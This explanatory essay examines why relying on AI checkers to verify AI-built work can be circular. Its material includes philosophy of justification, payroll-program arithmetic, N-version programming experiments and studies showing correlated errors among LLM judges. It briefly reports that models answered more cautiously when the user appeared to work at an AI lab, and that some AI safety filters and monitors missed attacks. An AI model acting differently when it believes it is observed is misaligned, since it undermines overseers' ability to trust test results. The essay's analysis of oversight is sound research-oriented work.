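# The circularity of using AI to explain and verify AI-built systems

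## What is the problem with using AI to check AI?

People increasingly use one AI system to check what another has made, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, a research report or a newly trained model, because AI now produces far more than people can read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*), and AI now does much of the reviewing too. The worry is that this checking is circular, because if people can assess neither the work nor the system that approved it, the approval may show only that two untested systems agree.

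Suppose model A writes a 40,000-line payroll program for a company, and model B reviews the program and passes it. Nobody at the company has time to read the code, and nobody has measured how often B passes faulty programs, so the company can't tell how much safer B's review makes it.

That depends on what share of A's faulty programs B passes. Suppose that one in ten of A's programs has a serious fault, and that B passes 95% of the sound ones. If B passes only 10% of the faulty ones, then out of 1,000 programs it passes 855 sound ones and 10 faulty ones, and the chance that a passed program is faulty drops from 10% to about 1.2%. If B instead passes 95% of the faulty ones, because it overlooks the same faults that A tends to make, the chance stays at 10% and the review has achieved nothing. The company cannot tell which of these two situations it is in.

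An *artifact* is anything an AI system has produced that someone wants to rely on, here the program. A *checker*, or verifier, is a person, program or AI system that passes or rejects an artifact, here model B. It checks the artifact against a *specification*, a precise statement of what the artifact should do or prove, here the tax rules and the company's pay scales in exact form. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable. For B's pass, this includes B's training, its instructions, the software that ran it, and the specification, and the company can inspect very little of it.

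The company might now ask a model C to review B's review. This *relocates the assumption* by replacing trust in one system with trust in another that is no easier to check. Alternatively, the payroll office could compare the program's results with 500 old payslips that clerks worked out by hand for the same employees. It would still have to assume that the clerks calculated correctly and that the payslips cover unusual cases, such as an employee who changes tax code mid-year. But a person can check those assumptions in an afternoon without consulting A, B or C. This is *grounding trust*, which means reducing what one must assume to something smaller that one can test without relying on the system in doubt.

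Grounding comes in degrees, since 500 correct payslips do not guarantee that the next one will be correct. The same test applies to any arrangement of AI checkers, however elaborate. It is whether the check leaves people with less to take on faith than before, and whether what remains is easier to check.

### Checking, explaining and vouching

People ask AI checkers to do three different jobs, and success at one of them often passes for success at another.

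Checking a result means deciding whether an artifact meets its specification. The most serious error here is a false pass, which lets a fault through into use, while a false alarm wastes somebody's time. Published figures do not always measure false passes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool that uses a team of AI agents to look for bugs in each proposed change to a program, and reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives better evidence about misses. It describes a review of past incidents on the company's claude.ai service, which found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. Failures in use revealed these bugs, so the estimate does not depend on any AI reviewer's opinion of what counts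 as a bug. The company's existing checks had also missed them, so they were probably harder to catch than average. But Anthropic attributes that code to its human engineers, so the estimate does not show how often Claude, the company's AI model, catches faults in code that Claude wrote.

Explaining how a system works is a different task because an explanation has to identify causes. Suppose the payroll program rounds every figure down, and B explains that the tax rules require it, when the real cause is an old routine that A copied from somewhere else. The danger is that B's explanation could convince everyone who reads it, and an engineer who wanted to change the rounding would look in the wrong place. A *faithful explanation* is one that matches what caused the system's behaviour, whether or not it convinces a reader.

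People want to use safety tests to vouch for how a trained model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried yet. The typical error is a test result that does not carry over to real use. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported one way this can happen, as Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). The researchers kept the tasks fixed and varied who the user appeared to be. The models' behaviour changed, and their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but they are still a problem because laboratory staff run many of the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits as the company's methods for assessing future behaviour, and acknowledges that each has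 limitations.

So a program can be correct even if the model's explanation of it is made up, and a model that has written a thousand correct programs may still do something harmful on the next task.

### Why people cannot simply check for themselves

Bodkin and colleagues argue that when people read AI-built programs themselves instead of having AI check them, the quantity of output overwhelms them long before its difficulty does. They studied pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit to a shared project, in more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. This measure is crude, because a reviewer who still leaves two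 comments on every request will score lower as requests get longer. Yet about 80% of the requests without signs of AI use received a human review throughout the period, so reviewers seem to be still formally approving code but paying less attention to each line.

The speed at which AI produces code makes the problem worse. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic now calls human review a bottleneck. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-review tools and so has an interest in the result, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code. But fewer than half said they review it before committing it, according to IT Pro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, and 38% said it takes longer to review than a colleague's code. Some staff at AI laboratories have stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote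 an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon as having "really no choice but to ask another astra" to deal with the first one's output (Astra is OpenAI's GPT-6 model). Roon recalls that people still read the code about one generation of models earlier.

Even when there are too many artifacts to read, people can check a sample. If a fraction *p* of the artifacts is faulty and a reader always recognises a fault, then *n* random picks will include at least one faulty artifact with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues use this arithmetic to plan audits in which staff must explain their own AI-assisted work without help from an AI. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits, and for a fault that affects one artifact in a thousand, it takes about 4,600. Sampling can therefore reveal widespread faults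 with little reading, but it is a poor way to rule out a rare and serious one.

The formula also depends on a reader who can recognise a fault. Some AI output may be too difficult for any expert to follow. More immediately, experts may be losing practice. In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at reading code and finding bugs in it.

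AI now does much of the checking. In March 2026 Anthropic said that it runs its automated reviewer on nearly every pull request, although a person still gives the approval. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of those that did, AI alone reviewed 59% and people alone 10%. In *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (November 2026), Woollacott reported on a survey in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, and some now use one AI to fact-check another.

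### Is checking easier than producing?

People usually defend this delegation by arguing that checking is easier than producing, which would let a less capable checker keep up with a more capable producer. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the standard example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person may struggle to find a subtle bug in a large program, but when a second AI points to a suspicious line, the person can tell fairly easily whether the bug is real.

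The principle has good support in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives several everyday examples, such as a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it does people good would take years.

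John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking a solution can be harder than producing one. NP problems don't show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

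Several readers replied that nobody has to accept every possible program. A customer who cannot tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for a plainer one, or for a proof along with it. This good reply changes the question from how hard an artifact is to check to what the producer must supply with it. In another example from the same discussion, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the product, on its own, as a product of exactly two primes is very hard. The check becomes easy again if the producer supplies the two primes. The reply does not cover a producer that is actively trying to deceive, which will look for programs that only seem plain.

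The discussion also brought out a distinction that Leike's example conceals. One example can prove that a program fails on some input, but no number of examples can prove that it works on every input unless they cover all the possibilities. B's two possible verdicts on the payroll program therefore differ greatly in value. If B rejects the program and names an employee whose tax comes out wrong, a clerk can confirm the error by doing the sum, without trusting B, but if B passes the program, the clerk has nothing to check. Repairing each fault that B names until it names no more does not help much, because the company then knows only that B can find no more faults, and the program may still have faults that B cannot detect.

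Good tests narrow the gap. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, a mathematics problem can be marked at a glance, and a thorough set of test cases makes code similarly quick to check. The old payslips served this purpose for the payroll program. But the value of the tests depends heavily on who prepares them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines what happens when an AI must write the answer key or the test suite itself. The ability to judge a given answer is not enough for this task, because the model must list everything that ought to count as acceptable, which is harder. Whatever it leaves out goes unnoticed and affects every later step. The resulting test suites also tend to reject correct solutions that differ from the ones the model listed. If B, rather than the clerks, composed the 500 payslips, and no invented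 employee changed tax code mid-year, the program would pass without anyone noticing that this case was untested.

Skill at producing work does not bring skill at checking it, either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that as models improved at solving problems during training, they did not improve as much at verifying their own solutions, though training them in verification did improve their solving. A company that knows B writes payroll programs well therefore still has to measure how well B reviews them.

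Statistics on how much AI work can be verified can mislead when the AI checker and the AI producer fail in the same ways. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this effect. In the model, the cost of checking a task is the price of a human check or a machine check, whichever is lower. Cheap AI checkers make more tasks worth checking, so the measured share of verifiable work looks steady. But if checker and producer share failures, the model multiplies the rate at which systems drift from what people intended by a factor that may be far greater than one. Real reliability can then fall while the measured share stays flat. The size of that factor for actual pairs of AI systems has to be measured.

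## Can a chain of checkers justify trust if every checker needs checking?

To measure how often a checker and a producer fail together, a company needs a way to tell which artifacts are faulty. If it uses another AI system for that, it has to check that system too, and then whatever it used to check that system. This sequence, in which each checker needs a further checker, is a *regress*. Philosophers have argued about regresses since antiquity, mostly about beliefs, and much of their work also applies to machines.

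### The regress argument

For the payroll company and model B, which passed the program, the argument goes like this:

1. B's pass gives the company a reason to rely on the program only if the company has a reason to rely on B.
2. Only a pass from some checker can give the company a reason to rely on B, and the same goes for every checker after B.
3. So the checks behind B's pass go on forever, or return to a checker that the company has already used, or stop at a checker that nobody has checked.
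4. An endless chain gives no reason to rely on anything, and neither does a circle or an unchecked stopping point.
5. So B's pass gives the company no reason to rely on the program.

The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics had a similar argument, the problem of the criterion, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. To know which beliefs are true, we must first know which sources are reliable, which we can't know without first knowing that some of the beliefs they produce are true.

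The argument isn't specific to AI. If it worked, it would also show that nobody has any reason to rely on an accountant or a thermometer, so presumably at least one premise is false. It is less obvious that we can justify trusting B the way we justify trusting thermometers.

### Endless chains, circles and stopping points

There are three traditional theories of justification, and each accepts one of the outcomes that the argument rules out.

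*Infinitism* accepts the endless chain, which can still give a definite probability that a checker is reliable. Suppose a checker has a 90% chance of being reliable if the checker that passed it is reliable, and a 60% chance if that checker is unreliable. The first checker then has an 85.8% chance of being reliable if the one four places back is certainly reliable, and an 85.0% chance if that one is certainly unreliable. In an endless chain the probability settles at 85.7%, so distant checkers hardly affect it. But the result depends entirely on the 90% and the 60%, and the company can learn those only by finding out, in some other way, how often checkers that pass are reliable.

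Real chains of checkers are short. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, points out that nobody can carry out a demonstration with infinitely many steps, and that people have only a few kinds of source for their beliefs, so anyone who kept going would soon return to a source already used. Similarly, a company that keeps adding AI reviewers will probably soon reach a model it has already used, or a closely related one, because few companies make the strongest models.

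*Coherentists* accept the circle, which they see as a web of beliefs that support one another. On this view, the company could trust A, B and C together because their outputs fit: A's program does what A's notes describe, B passes it, and C endorses B's review. The usual objection is that a set of claims can fit together and still be false. Fit is better evidence when the parts could easily have clashed, so its value here depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes. It counts for much more once the web includes something no model produced, such as the old payslips.

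*Foundationalism* accepts the stopping point, holding that some reasons need no further reason behind them. A clerk who adds up a column and gets 412 can rely on having seen the digits correctly, unless something suggests otherwise. Critics object that stopping anywhere is arbitrary. Alston replies that demanding more is arbitrary too. If seeing the digits is not enough without a justified belief that eyesight is reliable, it is hard to see why seeing them and having that belief should be enough without a further belief that the two together are reliable. At some point a condition has to be enough simply because it holds. This reply defends stopping points in general, but it doesn't show that B is a good one.

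### A checker that grades its own record

The obvious way to support B is to point to its record. Alston examined this kind of argument for sense perception. Someone collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But to check a belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, somebody has to look, either out the window or at a photograph. Unlike in an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion is not among the premises, but nobody could accept the premises without already trusting perception in practice. Alston called this *epistemic circularity*, which means relying on a source to show that the same source is reliable.

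Alston thought this does less damage than one would expect. If I can have good reason to believe there is a goldfinch simply because it looks that way and nothing counts against it, then I have good reason to accept the premises, and the conclusion follows from them by ordinary induction. The argument will not persuade anyone who seriously doubts perception. Alston also held that we can defend any belief we choose, but can never finish defending all the beliefs that our defences rely on.

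This is little comfort in B's case. Alston was writing about what he called basic sources, those for which any otherwise good argument has to draw on the source itself. Perception is plausibly one of them, since we have no other way to find out about goldfinches. B is not, because the company can avoid the circle by comparing B's verdicts with payslips. An AI checker would start to resemble a basic source, though, if the work were so difficult that only AI systems could judge it.

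A fuel gauge is a better match for B. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. The gauge in Roxanne's car is reliable, but she has no evidence of whether it is. One day it reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right that time. She does the same every day, whatever the reading, and never checks the tank with a dipstick. Eventually she notes that the gauge has a perfect record and infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and nearly all of them think something is wrong with the reasoning.

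Now suppose that B has reviewed 1,000 of A's programs, of which 900 are sound and 100 are faulty. To measure B's accuracy, the company shows it each program again with its earlier verdict and asks whether that verdict was right. At the false-pass rate of 10% from the earlier payroll example, 945 of B's verdicts were correct, and at the rate of 95%, only 860 were. But if B judges each program the same way the second time, it will approve all 1,000 of its old verdicts in either case, so a good checker and a nearly useless one will both score 100%.

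Self-grading can reveal some errors because language models do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose that B is wrong 10% of the time, at random, on each reading. Its two verdicts on a program will agree only 82% of the time, so the company will know that something is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point by Alvin Goldman about eyesight. If our vision failed at random, we would notice because our beliefs would be inconsistent, but we might never notice if it failed in a regular way. Self-grading can therefore catch an erratic checker but will miss one that makes the same mistake every time, which is the more worrying kind when the checker and the producer have had similar training.

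### Is it enough that the checker is in fact reliable?

*Reliabilism* avoids the regress by rejecting the first premise of the argument. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A child who sees a dog knows that a dog is there without having studied eyesight. Likewise, if B is reliable, the company can learn from B's pass that the program is sound, even if nobody has shown that B is reliable. Most reliabilists add that the belief is no longer justified if the person has reason to doubt the source.

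The trouble is that reliabilism seems to permit Roxanne's reasoning, since each step relies on her eyesight, her gauge or induction, all of which are reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory that lets us gain knowledge from a source before we know the source is reliable. His example, discussed in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, is a table that looks red. Cohen's son asks whether it might be a white table with red lights shining on it. The parent rules this out too easily, by reasoning that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not white with red lights on it.

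*The Problem of Easy Knowledge* describes how Cohen later changed the story so that the son has no doubts and is simply curious about how the parent knows. The parent's answer still seems defective, which suggests that the problem isn't just its failure to persuade a worried child. B could reason the same way about its own blind spots, concluding from the program's soundness that it has no fault, and therefore that B has not overlooked one.

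Titelbaum gives what I take to be the most useful account of what is wrong.

An investigation cannot support a claim if no result could have counted against that claim. Titelbaum calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts without justification for a claim, knows that the investigation will not provide any against it, and knows that it will provide some if the claim is true. In one example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man, and orders him to spend the evening describing his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if he has any and invent convincing ones if not. The king will hear similar stories either way, so he learns nothing from them, even if every story is true. Likewise, a company that asks a consistent B to grade B's own verdicts does not learn whether they are right, because B will approve them either way.

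Philosophers disagree about which step in the bootstrapping, if any, is at fault. Vogel proposed that nobody may use a rule to establish its own reliability. Jonathan Weisberg proposed that if the original evidence doesn't support a conclusion, intermediate steps drawn from that evidence can't support it either. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, consider Weisberg's ban too sweeping and argue that milder restrictions would be enough to protect reliabilism. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, denies that any step is faulty. Someone who tests their colour vision by looking at coloured cards and trusting what they see can predict before the first card that every judgement will seem correct, so they had the same reason to trust their eyes before the test as after it.

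Who is right makes little difference to the company, because self-grading adds nothing on any of these views. The company wants to find out whether B is reliable, and the reliabilist's claim that a reliable B gives it knowledge may be true but does not help with that. Alston later conceded the point in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, where he says that one can say just as well of crystal-ball gazing that, if it is reliable, its record can be used to show that it is.

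### What a pass is worth

The rule about tests that cannot fail can be stated exactly in terms of probability. A result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the ratio of those two likelihoods measures how strong the support is. B's perfect score from grading itself is equally likely whether B is good or bad, so the ratio is 1 and the score should not change the company's confidence in B.

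The same method gives the chance that an artifact is good once it passes a check. In the payroll example, the odds that an artifact is good start at 9 to 1. The better checker passes 95% of good artifacts and 10% of bad ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. That raises them to 85.5 to 1, or a 98.8% chance that the artifact is good.

Now suppose that in half of the bad cases the checker shares the producer's blind spot and always passes the artifact. In the other half it still passes 10%. Its overall pass rate for bad artifacts is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%. The ratio falls to 95/55, or about 1.7, and the odds that a passed artifact is good fall to about 15.5 to 1, a 94% chance. The share of passed artifacts that are faulty rises about fivefold, from 1.2% to 6%.

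The table gives the results for 1,000 artifacts, of which 900 are good. The checker passes 855 of the good ones in every row.

| Share of bad artifacts with a blind spot in common | Bad artifacts passed | Chance that a passed artifact is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 19 | 97.8% |
| 50% | 55 | 94.0% |
| 100% | 100 | 89.5% |

In the last row, an artifact that passes is slightly less likely to be good than an unchecked one, because the checker rejects a few good artifacts and no bad ones. Making the checker better at finding faults outside the common blind spot helps little. In the 50% row, even catching all of them would raise the chance that a passed artifact is good only from 94.0% to 94.5%.

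So the company needs to know how often B passes bad programs, and it can find out without another AI. Suppose it gives B 20 of A's programs that have already paid somebody the wrong amount. A checker that passes 10% of such programs will pass four or fewer of the 20 about 96% of the time, while one that passes 55% will do so about once in 650 attempts. This fairly small test, which B could fail, refutes the regress argument's second premise, that only another checker's pass can support a checker.

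However, the choice of programs matters a lot. If engineers plant the faults themselves, they may choose kinds that B catches and leave the blind spot it shares with A untested. If B has already been screening A's work, most failures that reach the payroll will be ones B missed, so testing B on them will make it look worse than it is.

### Where a chain can stop

Yin (2026) proposed in *Grading the Graders* that a chain of checkers can end in one of three places: a *decidable* procedure, which always finishes with a correct yes or no; a definition; or a convention, such as the agreed units at the end of a chain of instrument calibrations. Another language model does not qualify, because its errors may have the same causes as those of the model it is checking.

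Yin illustrates a decidable procedure with an algebra problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. A model answered *a* = 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirms that it works but doesn't reveal that 0 is missing. A solver can find the missing solution by computing the complete set, and then no other model is needed to check that the list is complete.

The solver's own code may still be wrong, since a problem can be decidable in theory while the program that decides it has a bug. The solver may also have been given the wrong problem. In Yin's own system, a language model sometimes wrote the condition to be checked, and the checker then confirmed a condition that might have been wrong. Yin acknowledges that having an endpoint does not guarantee that it is the right one. Many properties of programs also have no general decision procedure, so this kind of endpoint is not always available.

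Definitions settle a narrower question than the one people usually care about. In a set of fictional medical cases, Yin used the Alvarado score, a clinical rule that adds up points for eight findings in patients with suspected appendicitis. One record had so many gaps that the score could have been anything from 3 to 8, so it didn't support the model's confident diagnosis. Another record lacked a blood count, but the score had to be between 7 and 9, and every score in that range is high risk. The definition settles what the score is, but doctors had to study patients to learn whether a high score really goes with appendicitis.

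A convention is a firmer stopping point in one respect, because it cannot be false. It makes no sense to ask whether the metre is the correct length, although one can ask whether a particular ruler is a metre long. Similarly, Parliament or the tax authority sets the rates in the tax tables, so the payroll office does not need a checker to confirm that they are true. But the office must look at what the program does to know whether it applies those rates.

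Two of Yin's three chains also end in observations, which fit none of the three categories very well. The algebra checker stops at the solver, but the medical checker stops at the recorded facts of the case, and a third checker, which checks for signs that someone has hijacked a model, stops at a sample of the model's normal behaviour. These observations are legitimate stopping points in the foundationalist's sense, but they can be poor ones. After tuning, one version of the hijack detector still raised a false alarm on 30% of harmless cases, and no version caught more than 60% of the attacks that left no trace in the model's output.

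Yin therefore distinguishes a good endpoint from an accurate checker. Yin also tested NeMo Guardrails, a set of safety filters from the chip company Nvidia that rely on a language model's judgement and so have no endpoint of the approved kind. In 30 runs of each of two attacks, the filter on incoming text blocked every one, while the filter on outgoing text blocked none. Both filters are built on the same principle, so only testing could reveal this difference.

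The regress also applies to Yin's classification. To test whether others would apply it consistently, Yin had several AI raters grade about 50 verification schemes. They agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.77 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between AI raters and Yin was only 0.43 to 0.55. Yin accepts that agreement among AI raters shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that it is right. No independent human raters have tried it yet.

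## Do several AI checkers count as independent evidence?

Yin's AI raters agreed with one another far more than they agreed with Yin. This suggests that adding more AI checkers may not make up for one doubtful checker. A panel can work very well, but only if its members tend to miss different faults.

### What independence buys

Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of faulty programs, and the company uses a program only if all five pass it. If the misses are independent, so that one checker's miss doesn't make another's more likely, all five will pass a faulty program with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

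Now suppose all five miss the same 5% of faults, perhaps because they learned the same wrong rule about tax codes. Each checker still misses 10% overall, so its individual record is unchanged. But the panel now misses at least 5% of faults, 5,000 times as many as before. A *shared error* is a mistake that several checkers make on the same case because of a common cause.

To put this in general terms, let *c* be the share of faults in the common blind spot, and let *q* be the chance that a checker misses any other fault, independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* checkers miss a fault is then

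*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

Adding checkers shrinks only the second term, so the panel's miss rate cannot fall below *c*. If each checker misses a share *m* of all faults, then *m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, which gives *q* = (*m* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). The table uses *m* = 10%.

| Number of checkers | Faults all miss, no common blind spot | With a 1% blind spot | With a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
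| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

With a 5% blind spot, checkers after the second add almost no benefit and may do harm. If each checker also rejects 5% of sound programs, as B did in the payroll example, and those false alarms are independent, a panel of five will pass only 77% of sound programs.

Real blind spots have blurrier edges than this. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a more general model, based on work by Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s, in which some tasks are simply harder than others. Let *b* be the chance that the producer makes a fault on a given task and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a fault gets through is

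E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance term is positive when the tasks the producer tends to get wrong are also those on which the checker tends to miss faults. Suppose that on half the tasks the producer has a 2% chance of introducing a fault and the checker has a 2% chance of missing it, and that on the other half both chances are 18%. Each chance averages 10%, so multiplying the averages predicts that 1% of tasks will end with an undetected fault. The true figure is 1.64%, even though task difficulty is the only link between the two systems. Similar training can add to this effect.

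Ghanem also proposes measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the producer's faults by its miss rate on faults from elsewhere. If B misses 55% of A's faults but only 10% of those that engineers planted, the ratio is 5.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that A's faults are no harder for B to catch than faults from elsewhere.

### Twenty-seven programs, many of the same mistakes

Engineers ran into shared errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and a voting program compares the outputs and accepts the majority result. The method was expected to be very reliable, on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

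The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working from the same specification, students at a university in Virginia and another in California wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students had instructions not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

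Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, that would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is the vertex. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the students can't simply have picked them up from the same teachers.

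Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment. They blamed its result on casual classroom programming and inadequate tests, and pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, where six programs had hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA team had not tested for this. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities also found that programs did not fail independently, and one of the critics had taken part in it. Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger case on independence. However, all these programs were small and written by students, so the size of the effect in large professional systems remained uncertain.

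Extra versions still helped a lot in Knight and Leveson's experiment. When they combined their programs by voting in groups of three, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of roughly 40.

When the stakes are very high, testing may not be able to settle whether checkers are independent. American aviation rules were usually taken to allow a critical system at most one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability.

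Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile specification to AI coding agents. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

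Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times. Two better programs could easily outvote it, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. This is roughly what the common-cause formula predicts, since voting removed most of the failures unique to one program and left those that many programs shared.

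In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern over a wider range of work, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination of models beat the best single model. Mixing models helped more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

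### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

Those experiments compared systems that produce programs. A company that wants one model to judge another also needs to know whether models make the same factual errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, against about 13% by chance. In that second set, coming from the same company raised the rate by about seven percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

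Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people with nothing in common would often choose the same ones. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) deals with a related problem by estimating each task's difficulty from the failure rate of all the other models. It then checks whether two models fail together more often than expected for tasks of that difficulty. Joint failures on easy tasks are the most suspicious. A shared error does the same damage to someone relying on a panel whatever its cause, but if the cause is a hard question, replacing one of the models may not help.

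Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested what similarity does to judging. They began with a correction for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance alone. If the actual figure is 91%, they have gone half of the remaining distance to perfect agreement, and the basic measure is

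(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives each answer. They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the pattern held when the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

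Part of the explanation is probably that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment, so it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge will mark a correct answer as wrong if it contradicts its own. This seriously limits the use of today's models to judge better ones.

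Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before. They acknowledge that they showed a correlation between similarity and favourable judgements, but not that one causes the other.

*Self-preference* is a separate problem, in which a model favours its own work. Ghanem cites experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which language models recognised their own writing and rated it more highly than human judges did. A company that asks a model to choose between a draft the model wrote and one an employee wrote should at least get another judge. Goel's results suggest that the other judge should also make different mistakes from the model.

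### Eight reviewers worth fewer than three

The most direct test of a panel comes from scientific peer review. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026), eight language models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. A single model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as another person's would, but the eight models' combined scores were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. The models' scoring errors were also two to four times as correlated as people's.

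The arithmetic of averages shows how eight reviewers can be worth so few. If reviewers' errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* scores is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6, and no number of reviewers can be worth more than 3.3. (Mueller's figure is not quite the same thing, since it counts human reviewers, who also make some of the same errors.)

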